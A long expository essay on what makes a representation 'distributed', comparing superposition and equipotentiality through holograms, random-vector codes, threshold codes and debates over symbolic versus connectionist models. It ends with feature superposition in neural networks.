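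| After changing $b$ to 4 | ((5, 4), (5, 4)) | (9, 1) |
| What the first part establishes | $a$ is 5 and $b$ is 3 | $a$ and $b$ add up to 8 |
| Places used only for $a$ | The first entry in each pair | None |

If we consider only whole parts, the two codes are equally superposed, since every part changes when either number changes. The codes differ when we divide the parts further. The repeated pairs split into four entries, two for $a$ and two for $b$. The sum and difference don't split this way, even if we write them out in digits, because a change in either $a$ or $b$ can alter any digit. With 7 and 5, for instance, the sum is 12, and reducing either number by 3 changes it to 9.

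We can still recover $a$ from the second code by adding its parts and halving the sum, which gives $(8+2)/2 = 5$. But this calculation uses both parts and doesn't locate $a$ in any portion of the code. If calculations like this counted as dividing the code into parts, no code that preserved its items exactly would be superposed, because decoding it would always separate them.

What counts as a finer division therefore depends on the physical vehicle. Suppose we combine two single-digit numbers as $10a+b$, so that 5 and 3 become 53. If we write 53 on a paper label, the 5 and the 3 occupy different places. If we store it as 53 millivolts on a wire, no stretch of the wire holds the 5. Two identical labels are equipotential but lack this deeper kind of superposition, while two identical wires have both properties.

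Some vehicles have no obvious smallest part. Van Gelder notes in *Philosophy and Connectionist Theory* that the surface of a holographic plate isn't naturally partitioned, and the same is true of a sheet of wallpaper. This matters less for the wallpaper, because a single division that puts the petal and the leaf in separate pieces is enough to show that they are separable. Showing that two items are inseparable is harder, because it requires ruling out every admissible division.

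### What survives of the independence claim

Strict equipotentiality doesn't entail superposition that persists however finely we divide the parts. But the independence claim is weaker in this direction than in the other, where the Fourier transform is a counterexample under one fixed choice of parts and items. The wallpaper is a counterexample only if we treat the motif as a single item or look at the sheet on two scales.

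The two scales are unavoidable because the sheet is no longer strictly equipotential when the parts are smaller than one repeat. A scrap showing only the petal carries no information about the leaf. At the scale where the items have separate places, no part carries both.

Graded equipotentiality can still hold at the finer scale, although it may be weak. Suppose a motif consists of $m$ independent spots and the sheet repeats it $k$ times, so there are $mk$ spots in all. As with the nine harbour lamps, an item is lost only when all its copies are missing. To be sure of recovering the whole motif whichever spots remain, we therefore need at least

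$$(m-1)k+1$$

spots. With two spots and a hundred repeats, any 101 of the 200 are enough. With 50 spots in the motif, the requirement rises to 4,901 out of 5,000, or just over 98 per cent.

These figures assume the worst possible choice of missing spots. A single unbroken repeat contains only 1 per cent of the sheet's spots and still shows the whole motif, so the sheet resists a large tear much better than targeted pinpricks. In *Philosophy and Connectionist Theory*, Van Gelder makes the related point that spreading out a representation protects it only if it covers a large area compared with the likely damage.

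### The price in bits

Carrying the whole content in every part uses a lot of storage. Suppose four memory chips each hold 4 bits, so each chip has $2^4 = 16$ possible states. If there were 17 possible messages, at least two would put a chip in the same state, and nobody could tell from that chip alone which one was stored. A strictly equipotential code on these chips can therefore distinguish at most 16 messages, or 4 bits of content, even though their combined capacity is 16 bits.

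More generally, if each of $n$ parts can hold $c$ bits and each must determine the whole content by itself, the number of possible contents $M$ must satisfy

$$\log_2 M \leq c.$$

The parts could hold $nc$ bits between them, but the content is limited to $c$ bits, which is what one part could have held alone. If the parts differ in size, the smallest sets the limit. (Allowing any two parts to be enough, instead of any one, would double the limit for parts of equal size.)

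Superposition doesn't have this drawback. Suppose we have four chips and four 4-bit messages, A = 1011, B = 0110, C = 1100 and D = 0101. We could store each message on its own chip, or copy A onto every chip and leave out the others. We could also mix the messages. Each bit on chip 1 is 1 if an odd number of the corresponding bits in B, C and D are 1, and 0 otherwise. Chip 2 combines A, C and D by the same rule, chip 3 combines A, B and D, and chip 4 combines A, B and C.

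| | Separate messages | Copies of A | Mixed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip 1 | 1011 | 1011 | 1111 |
| Chip 2 | 0110 | 1011 | 0010 |
| Chip 3 | 1100 | 1011 | 1000 |
| Chip 4 | 0101 | 1011 | 0001 |
| Content | 16 bits | 4 bits | 16 bits |
| Possible contents | 65,536 | 16 | 65,536 |
| Contents still possible if we read only one chip | 4,096 | 1 | 4,096 |

To recover A from the mixed code, we apply the odd-number rule to chips 2, 3 and 4. Their first bits are 0, 1 and 0, which gives 1, and the remaining positions give 0, 1 and 1. This works because A contributed to all three chips, while each of the other messages contributed to exactly two and so cancels out. We can recover the other messages the same way, leaving out chip 2 for B, chip 3 for C and chip 4 for D.

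Each bit of a mixed chip depends on three messages, so dividing the chips further doesn't separate the messages. The four chips still hold exactly as much as they would with one message each. The Fourier transform also loses no capacity, even with full superposition. A superposed code can waste capacity, as the Hopfield network does, but superposition doesn't require it.

The copies do protect message A, which survives the failure of any three chips. The mixed code has no such protection, and a single failure can affect more messages. If chip 1 fails when the messages are stored separately, we lose only A. In the mixed code, we can still recover A from the remaining chips, but we can't read B, C or D. In both cases, 16 of the 65,536 possible contents remain, so the same amount of information is missing.

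Using more storage doesn't guarantee equipotentiality either. Van Gelder compares writing a number in binary with writing it as a string of bits whose length equals the number. The number 12 takes four bits in binary, as 1100, and twelve bits as a row of 1s. He says that neither form has a particular advantage in reliability. This slightly understates the reliability of the longer form, since erasing one of its marks changes 12 to 11, while changing the first digit of 1100 to 0 leaves only 4. But no single mark in the row shows that the number is 12, even though the row uses three times as many bits.

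The human body uses an enormous amount of storage for copies of the same DNA. Each parent contributes about three billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each takes 2 bits, and the two sets come to about 1.5 gigabytes. An adult has roughly three trillion cells with a nucleus, but apart from mutations and the rearranged genes in immune cells, together they contain no more distinct sequence than the fertilised egg did.

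## How can one representation have both properties?

The best-known examples of distributed representation have both properties, at least to some degree, which is probably the main reason people confuse the two. The usual example is the hologram, a photographic record from which a beam of light can recreate a three-dimensional scene. Westlake (1970), in *The possibilities of neural holographic processes within the brain*, used "distributedness" for the property that lets any small portion of a hologram reconstruct the entire scene. He thought only holographic processes had this property, but wallpaper with a repeating pattern has it too. Cavanagh, in *Two Classes of Holographic Processes Realizable in the Neural Realm*, called the hologram a "redundant or distributed memory" for the same reason.

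Both were describing equipotentiality. But a hologram also satisfies the 1986 definition, because every region of the plate helps record many points of the scene. Anyone who learns the word "distributed" from this example could take it to mean either property.

### How a hologram works

A light wave has an amplitude, which is its height, and a phase, which is the point it has reached in its cycle. A photographic plate responds only to intensity, which depends on the amplitude. An ordinary photograph therefore loses the phase, and with it most of the information about the direction the light came from. In his Nobel lecture, *Holography, 1948-1971*, Gabor (1971) recalls that the solution came to him at Easter 1947, which was to have a second, known wave reach the plate at the same time, so that the plate would record how the two compared.

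In the usual arrangement, a laser beam is split in two. The object beam lights the scene, which scatters some of the light onto the plate. The reference beam reaches the plate without touching the scene. Where the crests of the two waves coincide, the plate receives a lot of light, and where a crest meets a trough, it receives little. This makes a pattern of very fine light and dark fringes that looks nothing like the scene.

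If $S$ is the wave from the scene and $R$ is the reference wave, both written as complex numbers, the plate records

$$|R+S|^2 = |R|^2 + |S|^2 + R^*S + RS^*,$$

where the asterisk reverses a wave's phase. To view the hologram, we shine the reference beam alone through the developed plate, which multiplies $R$ by the recorded pattern. The third term then becomes $|R|^2S$. The reference beam has about the same strength everywhere, so this is the original wave from the scene, phase included, at a different brightness. An eye in its path receives the same light as it would from the scene itself.

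The other terms produce stray light and a second image. In Gabor's early holograms, these lay directly behind or in front of the picture and spoiled it. In *Wavefront Reconstruction Photography*, Leith and Upatnieks describe how they fixed this at the University of Michigan in the early 1960s. They brought the reference beam in at an angle, so that the unwanted terms left the plate in other directions.

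### What a fragment preserves

A rough object, such as a statuette, scatters light from each point of its surface over the whole plate. NASA concludes from this, in a patent on holography, that a small piece of a broken plate can reconstruct the complete object with only a loss of detail. The same scattering causes the superposition, since each region of the plate receives light from all over the object.

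Scattering is only part of the explanation. Like a Fourier coefficient, a single grain of the plate depends on the whole but doesn't determine it, because countless scenes could have produced the same intensity there. A fragment is useful because it contains many grains, and the spacing of the fringes across them shows the directions the light came from.

The width of the fragment limits how finely it can separate those directions. Suppose two bright points in the scene are a distance $d$ apart, and both are about $z$ from a plate of width $s$. As we move from one edge of the plate to the other, the difference between our distances from the two points changes by about $ds/z$. If that change is much less than one wavelength, $\lambda$, the two points produce nearly the same fringes and we cannot tell them apart. Setting it equal to one wavelength gives the smallest detail the plate can resolve,

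$$d = \frac{\lambda z}{s}.$$

*Resolution enhancement in digital holography by self-extrapolation of holograms* (Latychevskaia and Fink, 2013) gives the same rule. With red laser light of 633 nanometres and a scene 30 cm away, a 10 cm plate resolves about 2 micrometres and a piece 1 cm wide resolves about 19. The rule assumes that the distance is much larger than the width, but the fuller formula in *Inverted Gabor holography principle for tailoring arbitrary shaped three-dimensional beams* (2015) changes the figure for the whole plate only from 1.90 to 1.93 micrometres. The width in the rule is the width of the usable fringes. Noise can hide the fringes before they reach the plate's edge, and trimming the edge then does not worsen the resolution (*Criteria for objects suitable for reconstruction from holograms and diffraction patterns*, 2024).

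According to Latychevskaia (2019), in *Lateral and axial resolution criteria in incoherent and coherent optics and holography*, two points in laser light need about twice the separation given by this rule to look clearly distinct. That fits one of Latychevskaia and Fink's simulations, in which two points were 6 micrometres apart. The full hologram had a resolution of 1 micrometre and separated them perfectly. The central piece, a quarter as wide, had a resolution of 4 micrometres and showed two barely distinguishable smears.

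A person looking through the 1 cm piece might not notice any blur, because an unaided eye 30 cm from an object can't separate details much less than 90 micrometres apart. The restricted view would be more obvious. The full plate is like a window 10 cm wide that shows the scene from directions spanning about 19 degrees, while the piece spans only about 2 degrees. Leith and Upatnieks photographed a toy tank through circles of their hologram only 3 mm across. One circle showed the tank from below and another from above, with the gun barrel in a different place against the hull.

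If a coin lies behind the tank and is visible only from above, the lower piece of the plate does not record it. A hologram of a deep scene is therefore not equipotential with respect to everything the whole plate can show.

Even for a flat picture, whether the hologram counts as equipotential depends on the size of the items. If each item is the brightness of a patch 0.1 mm across, all of them can be recovered approximately from the 1 cm piece. If each item is a spot 2 micrometres across, the piece blurs about a hundred spots into one, and almost no information about any single spot remains. A hundred such pieces make up the plate, and each can resolve about a hundredth as many spots as the whole. Each piece carries only a coarse version of the scene rather than a full copy, so the hologram avoids the loss of capacity that comes with strict equipotentiality.

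### Diffuse light

The lighting also matters. Light from a smooth object, such as a photographic slide, mostly travels straight on, so each point of the slide affects only a small area of the plate. Gabor says his early holograms were like this. A corner of such a plate may have no usable record of the slide's opposite corner, much like a corner of an ordinary photograph.

Frosted glass between the laser and the slide solves the problem by scattering the light, which spreads the record of each point over the whole plate. The plate then looks like random noise. Gabor reports that any piece large enough to contain the object's diffraction pattern (the pattern its light forms on the plate) can reconstruct the whole object, "only with more noise".

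Scattered laser light adds noise to the image in the form of speckle, a grainy texture with grains about as large as the smallest detail the hologram resolves. A patch of the image 0.1 mm across contains about 2,800 grains if we use the whole 10 cm plate, but only about 28 if we use the 1 cm piece. Averaging over the grains leaves the patch's brightness uncertain by about 2 per cent with the whole plate and 19 per cent with the piece.

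Latychevskaia and Fink give an example in which a piece of a hologram could not reproduce the whole object without this help. They used an undiffused beam to make a hologram of four circles, each 5 micrometres wide. When they reconstructed the object from only a quarter of the hologram, taken from the lower part, some of the circles were missing. The missing circles appeared after they ran 300 rounds of a calculation that assumed that the object occupied a small area and could not add light to the beam. The piece therefore held enough information to recover all four circles, but only when combined with some prior knowledge of the object.

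### Several scenes on one plate

We can also store whole scenes on top of one another. After the first exposure, we change the direction of the reference beam, put a new scene in place and expose the same plate again. The plate now contains the terms $R_1^*S_1$ from the first exposure and $R_2^*S_2$ from the second. Shining $R_1$ through it recreates $S_1$ as before. It also produces $R_1R_2^*S_2$, but that wave travels in a different direction because the two reference beams had different directions, so the scenes don't overlap.

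Gabor reports that Leith and Upatnieks could soon store twelve pictures in one emulsion. He adds that by 1971, 100 or even 300 pages of print could fit in an area that would hold one page in ordinary photography. *Wavefront reconstruction*, Leith and Upatnieks's patent, states that images can be stacked on a plate until it becomes too dense. It also states that each piece of a cut plate gives a full-sized image, which is dimmer unless the whole beam is concentrated on that piece.

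If the items are scenes, the plate superposes them more thoroughly than the wallpaper does. The darkness of every spot depends on all the exposures, so no piece of the plate, however small, belongs to only one scene. Any fair-sized piece also still reproduces every scene.

### Random strings and majority votes

Kanerva's *Fully Distributed Representation* achieves the same combination without optics, using long strings of random bits. A majority vote over three such strings, A, B and C, produces a fourth, X, whose bit at each position is the more common value among the three. X differs from A only where B and C both differ from A, which happens a quarter of the time. X therefore agrees with A on 75 per cent of bits, and with B and C equally often, whereas two unrelated strings agree on about 50 per cent.

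Every bit of X depends on all three strings, so the superposition is full. A single bit is also weak evidence about each of them. If it matches the corresponding bit of a candidate string, the odds that the candidate was one of the three rise by a factor of 1.5, and if it doesn't match, they halve.

Many weak pieces of evidence add up. If we keep $n$ bits, an unrelated string will match about $n/2$ of them, with a standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation) of $\sqrt{n}/2$. A should match about $3n/4$, which is $n/4$ more. This gives A a margin of $\sqrt{n}/2$ standard deviations. The last column of the table shows how often A would be the best match in a list of 1,000 strings if the other 999 were unrelated to X.

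| Bits kept | Expected matches with A | Expected matches by chance | Margin in standard deviations | A is the best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7,500 | 5,000 | 50 | practically always |
| 100 | 75 | 50 | 5 | about 97% of the time |
| 10 | 7.5 | 5 | about 1.6 | about 4% of the time |

So we can discard 99 per cent of X and still usually identify all three strings. Accuracy falls gradually as we discard more. With only 10 bits it is low, but still far above the 0.1 per cent we would get by guessing.

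These figures assume that the loss is blind to the contents. About 2,500 of the 10,000 bits disagree with A. Someone who knew which they were could keep all of them, plus 2,500 of the bits that agree, and A would look like an unrelated string even though half the code was intact. (B and C would become easier to identify, because both of them agree with X wherever A doesn't.)

Adding more strings to the vote also means we need a larger piece of the code to recover them, though the code stays fully superposed. With fifteen strings, X agrees with each on only about 60 per cent of bits, by Kanerva's formula, so we would need about 570 bits instead of 100 to keep a margin of 5 standard deviations.

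### Records and sentences

Kanerva uses majority votes to store structured records. Suppose a record says that someone's name is Pat, their sex is male and their age is 66. Each of the six terms (*name*, *Pat*, *sex*, *male*, *age* and *66*) has its own random string of 10,000 bits. To bind *name* to *Pat*, we compare their strings and write a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match. Comparing the result with *name* in the same way gives back *Pat*. The record is the majority vote of the three bound pairs.

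We look up the name by applying *name* to the whole record. The result agrees with *Pat* on 75 per cent of bits, while the other two pairs turn into noise. A separate *clean-up memory*, which stores every valid string, then returns the closest match.

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, does something similar with lists of ordinary numbers. He binds two lists by an operation called circular convolution, which multiplies their entries together in every combination and adds up the products in groups. For lists of three numbers, $(c_0, c_1, c_2)$ and $(x_0, x_1, x_2)$, the first number of the result is

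$$t_0 = c_0x_0 + c_2x_1 + c_1x_2,$$

and the other two follow the same pattern with the subscripts shifted. Each number in the result depends on every number in both lists, yet the result is no longer than either of them. Several bound pairs can therefore be added into one list of the same length. A closely related operation approximately reverses the binding, and a clean-up memory deals with the noise.

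Plate represents "Mark ate the fish" as the sum of a list for *eat*, a list binding *Mark* to the role of eater, and a list binding *the fish* to the role of thing eaten. The sum can then fill a role in a larger sentence, such as "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish". This avoids the difficulty Hinton and colleagues had with the chimpanzees and their onions, because the roles distinguish the two participants without separate groups of units. *Hyperdimensional Computing* (Kanerva, 2009) groups both codes with other methods that compute with very long random vectors.

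Plate chose the word "holographic" because memories based on convolution are closely related to holographic storage. Like holograms, these memories tolerate damage. If we lose some of the numbers in a list at random, the margin for recognising each item falls in proportion to the square root of the fraction that remains, as it does in Kanerva's code.

Much of this tolerance comes from how little content the codes hold. Three strings chosen from 1,000 amount to about 30 bits, which Kanerva's code spreads over 10,000 bits. In Plate's example, three pairs chosen from 1,024 items come to slightly less than 60 bits and fit easily into 512 numbers. Plate acknowledges that such a list stores its items with very poor fidelity. It contains enough information to pick the right items out of the clean-up memory but not enough to rebuild them. Without the clean-up memory, even an undamaged record would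 return only a noisy version of *Pat*. A piece of one of these codes carries the whole content in the sense that it is enough to identify the right items among known candidates.

### Changing one property while keeping the other

In holograms and majority votes, the quality of recovery declines gradually as parts go missing. In other schemes, it can collapse at a definite point. Suppose we store two numbers from 0 to 6, $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, in four parts. Each part is the remainder after dividing one of the sums $a+b$, $a+2b$, $a+3b$ and $a+4b$ by 7. The sums are 8, 13, 18 and 23, so the parts are 1, 6, 4 and 2.

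Any two of these parts let us recover both numbers. The first two differ by $b$, so $b = 6-1 = 5$. Then $a = 1-5 = -4$, which is 3 when we count in sevens. The first and last parts differ by $3b$, so $3b$ must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. The only value of $b$ from 0 to 6 that works is again 5.

One part alone gives no information about either number separately. If we know only that the first part is 1, $a$ could still be anything from 0 to 6, and each value of $a$ goes with a different $b$, so $b$ could be anything from 0 to 6 too. The part does give information about the two numbers jointly, because it reduces the 49 possible pairs to 7. The error on each number is therefore as bad as guessing until we have a second part, when it drops to zero. This is a *threshold code*, and compact discs use codes from the same broad family to recover data lost to scratches.

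The threshold code has full superposition, and any two of its four parts are enough to recover both numbers. We can change either property without affecting the other. The table compares the threshold code with three other ways of storing the same numbers in four parts, again counting in sevens.

| What the four parts store | Values | Parts that depend on both numbers | Parts needed to be sure of both numbers |
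|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b,\ a+2b,\ a+3b,\ a+4b$ | 1, 6, 4, 2 | 4 | any 2 |
| $a,\ b,\ a+b,\ a+2b$ | 3, 5, 1, 6 | 2 | any 2 |
| $a+b,\ a+b,\ a+b,\ a+2b$ | 1, 1, 1, 6 | 4 | all 4 |
| $a,\ a,\ b,\ b$ | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 0 | any 3 |

The code $a,\ b,\ a+b,\ a+2b$ has half as many shared parts as the first code, but any two parts still determine both numbers. If we instead store $a+b$ three times and $a+2b$ once, all four parts are shared, but we can't recover the two numbers if we lose $a+2b$, because only copies of the same sum remain. Storing each number twice involves no sharing, but we can still recover both numbers after losing any one part, so this code tolerates loss better than the one with the repeated sum.

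Sharing still has a practical advantage because it requires fewer parts. Both codes that survive any two losses use sharing, and each has four parts. Without sharing, we would need three copies of each number, or six parts in all.

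## Which of the two properties makes a representation distributed?

For van Gelder, superposition alone makes a representation distributed. His criterion therefore includes the Fourier transform of a picture, even though no single coefficient is enough to recover the picture, but excludes wallpaper, where any large enough scrap shows the whole motif.

LibreTexts quotes his two reasons for defining distribution as superposition. The definition excludes very many kinds of representation, so the term makes a useful distinction, and it still covers "virtually all paradigm cases of distribution" in brain research, connectionism, psychology and optics. The alternatives do worse. Extension would count ordinary photographs as distributed. Equipotentiality would count backup copies, and it would exclude most neural network memories because no single weight specifies a stored pattern.

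On this view, equipotentiality is an extra property that some distributed representations have. A hologram is distributed because the points of the scene share the plate, whether or not a fragment can show the whole scene. It is doubtful whether the maze habit of Lashley's rats was distributed in van Gelder's sense, because it may have been made up of separate pieces scattered over the cortex.

So far this is an argument about what the word "distributed" means, and the answer depends on which examples we start from. Westlake used "distributedness" for the ability of a hologram fragment to reproduce the whole image, and anyone who starts from that example will arrive at equipotentiality. But van Gelder wanted more than a definition, and in *Distributed Representation* he develops the intuition that distributed representations form a "natural genus", a kind whose members share deep similarities.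 If they do, that should have consequences, and the boldest one he drew is that distributed representations cannot be symbolic.

### Can a superposed representation be symbolic?

The argument depends on a strict view of symbols, which van Gelder (1989) sets out in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*. On this view, a symbolic expression must physically contain its constituents, as the written formula (P&Q) contains a P and a Q. Van Gelder calls this *concatenative* composition. To be *functionally* compositional, a scheme only needs reliable procedures for building expressions from constituents and recovering those constituents, even if the expressions don't contain them.

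His example is a way of coding logical formulas as numbers. If "not" has the number 3 and P has the number 5, "not P" becomes $2^3 \times 3^5 = 1944$. Factoring 1944 into primes recovers the 3 and the 5 as exponents, but no part of the numeral 1944 is a 3 or a 5.

If several constituents are superposed, the same parts represent all of them, so no part belongs to one constituent alone. The representation therefore isn't symbolic, provided that symbolic expressions contain their constituents. The argument depends on this premise, which van Gelder defends by quoting the people who held the symbolic view. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, for example, wrote that a classical machine's expression for "A and B" literally contains an expression for A. They needed this claim because they explained thinking by what symbols cause, and a symbol has to be present to cause anything.

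One might reply that the physical layout is only a detail of implementation. Full-disk encryption typically scrambles text in blocks of 16 bytes, so every stored bit in a block depends on every letter in it. The letters are fully superposed, yet the word processor that opens the file is an ordinary symbolic program. Van Gelder could answer that the computer decrypts the block first, so the program works on the symbols themselves. I think he would be right, but this answer limits the thesis to systems that work directly on the superposed vehicle.

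In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky represents a sentence in a network by multiplying the numbers for each role by the numbers for whatever fills it, then adding the results. Suppose John is (2, 1) and the girl is (5, 3). The table shows two sentences under two choices of numbers for the roles of lover and beloved.

| | Roles (1, 1) and (1, −1) | Roles (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
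|---|---|---|
| John loves the girl | (7, 4) and (−3, −2) | (2, 1) and (5, 3) |
| The girl loves John | (7, 4) and (3, 2) | (5, 3) and (2, 1) |

With the first choice, every number depends on both people. We can still find the lover by adding the two pairs and halving the result, which gives (2, 1) for the first sentence. We can also swap the lover and the beloved by reversing the signs in the second pair, without working out who either of them is.

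Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is *systematic*, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They argued that only classical representations offered a real hope of explaining this. Van Gelder replied that a network could in principle have the same ability, though he admitted that connectionists had scarcely begun to build the necessary processes. The sign reversal is a small example of such a process.

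The table's last column is a problem for the non-symbolic thesis, because it uses the same scheme with different numbers for the roles and gives each person a separate pair. The two versions differ only by sums and differences, which the next layer of a network can compute with its ordinary weights. Apart from noise and damage, then, both versions can do the same things. The thesis is true of the physical layout, but the layout makes little difference here to what the system can do. Van Gelder's definition is also loose, since it lets a constituent be a "part or feature" of the expression. If half the sum of the two pairs counts as a feature, John is a constituent even when the two people don't have separate pairs.

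Boleda argues in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* that language models allow both continuous, distributed representations and discrete, symbol-like ones, and that they learn to use both. Van Gelder could accept this, since symbol-like behaviour doesn't require symbols in his strict sense. But a language model also keeps a separate list of numbers for each word or word fragment in its input, so its representation of the whole input is concatenative, even if the items within each list are superposed.

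### Haugeland's alternative

Superposition and equipotentiality both concern how the parts of a vehicle correspond to its content. The philosopher John Haugeland thought that kinds of representation differ in the structure of their contents. Roth's *Haugeland on Representational Genera* explains this by contrasting sentences with pictures, which on the usual view can have the same content and differ only in how they represent it. On Haugeland's view, "The Earth is round" identifies an object and a property, while a silhouette of the Earth represents only a pattern of light and dark from some viewpoint. If the Earth were transparent, the sentence would still be true but the silhouette would be wrong.

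This would explain why describing a picture in words takes knowledge, since the describer has to supply content that the picture doesn't have. A camera can turn a written page into a picture without understanding the words, but Haugeland doesn't count this as a counterexample. He argues that the photograph *records* the writing but doesn't represent what the writing represents.

If Haugeland is right, distributed representations are a distinct kind only if they have a distinct kind of content, and neither superposition nor equipotentiality defines them. In his encyclopedia entry, *Distributed vs. local representation*, Van Gelder concedes that defining distribution by correspondence "may be misguided" and cites Haugeland's suggestion.

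The two approaches disagree about actual cases. A program with no information about the world can turn a photograph into its Fourier transform and back, so neither has content that the other lacks. If both represent the scene, then both are picture-like on Haugeland's approach, although only the transform is superposed when we count points as items. For the same reason, 1944 and "not P" would both be language-like, whereas van Gelder counts only "not P" as symbolic. If we say instead that the transform merely records the photograph, we need a way to tell recording from representing, and that presumably depends on how the vehicle is used.

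Readers of Roth's post raised other doubts. One pointed out that a sentence and a picture can share their content if "content" means the things they refer to, and that Haugeland's claim is easier to accept if "content" means the way they present those things. (Haugeland's footnote says that he meant the object as the representation portrays it.) Another proposed a continuum from full-scale models through photographs, drawings and the London Underground map to sentences. Roth objected that photographs have no subject and predicate, so adding sentences to a description only adds more content of the wrong kind.

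Much of this question is about the word "content". The rest is about whether trained networks acquire a kind of content that sentences and pictures can't express, such as a practical skill. Finding that a network's code is superposed wouldn't settle that, because a superposed code can store a page of text or a photograph equally well.

### Does superposition set connectionism apart?

Many people also hoped that distribution would separate connectionist models from classical ones. The psychologist Michael Dawson, who wrote the LibreTexts textbook page, argues that superposition can't separate them because some classical models use it too. Feature lists and semantic networks define a concept by its links to features. *Robin* and *penguin* both link to *has wings*, so one feature helps represent several concepts. He makes a similar point about coarse coding, since overlapping circles in a Venn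 diagram also narrow down an answer together.

The objection works against one version of van Gelder's definition. Van Gelder counts items as superposed if their patterns of activity use the same units, and associations as superposed if they share a set of weights. Patterns of activity usually occur one at a time, and if that is enough for superposition, a feature list has as much of it as a neural network. But the weights store all the associations at the same time. A semantic network doesn't store knowledge this way, because each concept has its own links. We can delete the link from *penguin* to *has wings* without changing what the semantic network stores about robins.

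Activating several concepts at once over shared units creates a different problem. In a letter layer like the one Plaut and McClelland describe, the words *tin* and *map* together activate the same six units as *tip* and *man*. *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) calls such ambiguous blends the "superposition catastrophe". In that paper, a network trained to hold several words at once over the same units learned units that stood for single letters or words, and it learned more of them as superposition increased.

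A neural network's representations aren't necessarily distributed. In *Challenging the widespread assumption that connectionism and distributed representations go hand-in-hand*, Bowers concludes that distribution is a specific claim about how knowledge is structured, which connectionists can accept or reject. Dawson reached a similar view after he, Medler and Kingstone trained a network with 16 hidden units (the units between input and output) on a logic problem. They removed one unit at a time and found that the more local a unit's role was, the more severe and specific the fault.

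In *Superpositional connectionism* (1993), the philosopher Andy Clark defends superposition as something distinctive. He was replying to Marinov, who had compared neural networks with programs that learn decision trees (sequences of questions that sort cases into categories) and concluded that the line between symbolic and "subsymbolic" systems was spurious. Clark concedes that classical systems can also break concepts into tiny features and learn from statistics, and that the two kinds of system may solve the same problem equally well. He thinks the difference shows up while they are learning, and when they go on to learn something else.

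A unit with two weights is enough to show what he means. Its output is the first input times the first weight, plus the second input times the second weight. Both weights start at 0, and each lesson changes them by the smallest amount that gives the right answer.

| Lesson | Weights afterwards | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs (1, 1) should give 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
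| Inputs (1, 0) should give 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Inputs (1, 1) should give 2 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Inputs (1, 0) should give 0 | 0 and 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

After the first lesson, the unit gives an answer for (1, 0), which it has not been trained on. The second lesson corrects that answer but makes the answer to the first case less accurate. If the lessons keep alternating, the weights approach 0 and 2, which satisfy both. A decision tree could add a branch for the second case without changing its answer to the first.

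This is a difference in what the systems do, so the dispute isn't just about a word. But superposition allows interference without guaranteeing it. If the second lesson had used the inputs (1, −1), it would have changed both weights but left the output for (1, 1) at exactly 2, whatever the new target was. The unit also isn't unique to connectionism, since statisticians can fit an ordinary regression by the same rule. Clark has identified an important consequence of storing things in shared weights, but it can occur in any system that stores things that way.

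Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, reviewed a later book in which Clark listed superpositional storage as one of connectionism's three selling points. Stich cites McLaughlin and Warfield, who describe other researchers' comparisons in which classical programs recognised patterns about as accurately as networks, learned much faster and also coped gracefully with damage. These results weaken broad claims that networks learn better, but they don't address Clark's narrower point about learning one task after another. Stich's other objection, that Clark never explains what it takes for part of a network to represent something, is harder to answer. A weight can affect the network's response to a hundred patterns, but without such an explanation we can't say that it helps represent all hundred.

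### Dropping the single term

We could report the two properties separately instead of arguing over the word "distributed". For Kanerva's majority vote, we would report that every bit depends on all three strings, and that a random 1 per cent of the bits is usually enough to identify them. This is clumsier than the single word, but an engineer could use it to predict what happens if half the memory fails.

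This means giving up van Gelder's natural genus, but I don't think we lose much by doing so. The effects Clark describes come from shared weights, and resistance to damage comes from redundancy. We can study both without a further property that unites them. Van Gelder later took a somewhat similar approach in *Representing Aspects of Language* (Port and van Gelder 1991), which offers a framework for comparing schemes of compositional representation.

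Recent work on language models gives another reason to avoid a single verdict. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that one network can contain several vehicles and several formats, and that we should distinguish the content stored in its weights from the content of the activations passing through it. Some of the content may also lie in relations between activations. An attention head, the component that lets a language model use information from other words, compares two words by multiplying the matching entries in lists of numbers made from them and adding the results. For the lists (1, 2) and (3, 1), the score is $1 \times 3 + 2 \times 1 = 5$. The score depends on both lists, so it can make a relation that neither vehicle carries by itself available to the rest of the network.

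Mallory also changed his mind about redundancy. He had defined some kinds of representation by a one-to-one match between vehicles and contents, which rules out two vehicles with the same content. Corey Maley criticized this definition and persuaded him to prefer a looser one that allows duplicates. A one-to-one rule would exclude the simplest equipotential codes, which consist of copies.

Mallory also considers it important which differences in the vehicle affect the network's operations. A list of numbers can vary in many ways that don't affect later processing. If we count all of that variation as content, we can find superposition that the network doesn't use. A report on either property therefore needs to specify the parts, the items and the operations that read them.

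## Is superposition in today's neural networks the same property?

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks work internally, use "superposition" in a narrower sense. A layer has superposition in this sense when it represents more features than it has dimensions. We can call this *feature superposition*. It always involves some features sharing neurons, but features can share every neuron in a layer without outnumbering its dimensions.

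A *feature* is a property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. A layer with $m$ neurons has $m$ activations, which we can treat as a point in an $m$-dimensional space. On the usual account, each feature has its own direction in that space. The layer represents several features at once by adding their directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present.

To read a feature, we multiply the activations by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and add up the results. If all the directions are at right angles, no feature affects the reading of any other. But an $m$-dimensional space has room for only $m$ such directions. With more than $m$ features, some directions overlap, and turning on one feature changes the readings of others, which is called *interference*. Interference can be mild in a large layer, because the number of directions that can be almost at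 right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Interference also matters less when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. Suppose one neuron represents two on-off features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, with the value $f_1 - f_2$. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, gives $f_1$ when applied to this value and $f_2$ when applied to its negative. This fails only when both features are on, because they cancel out.

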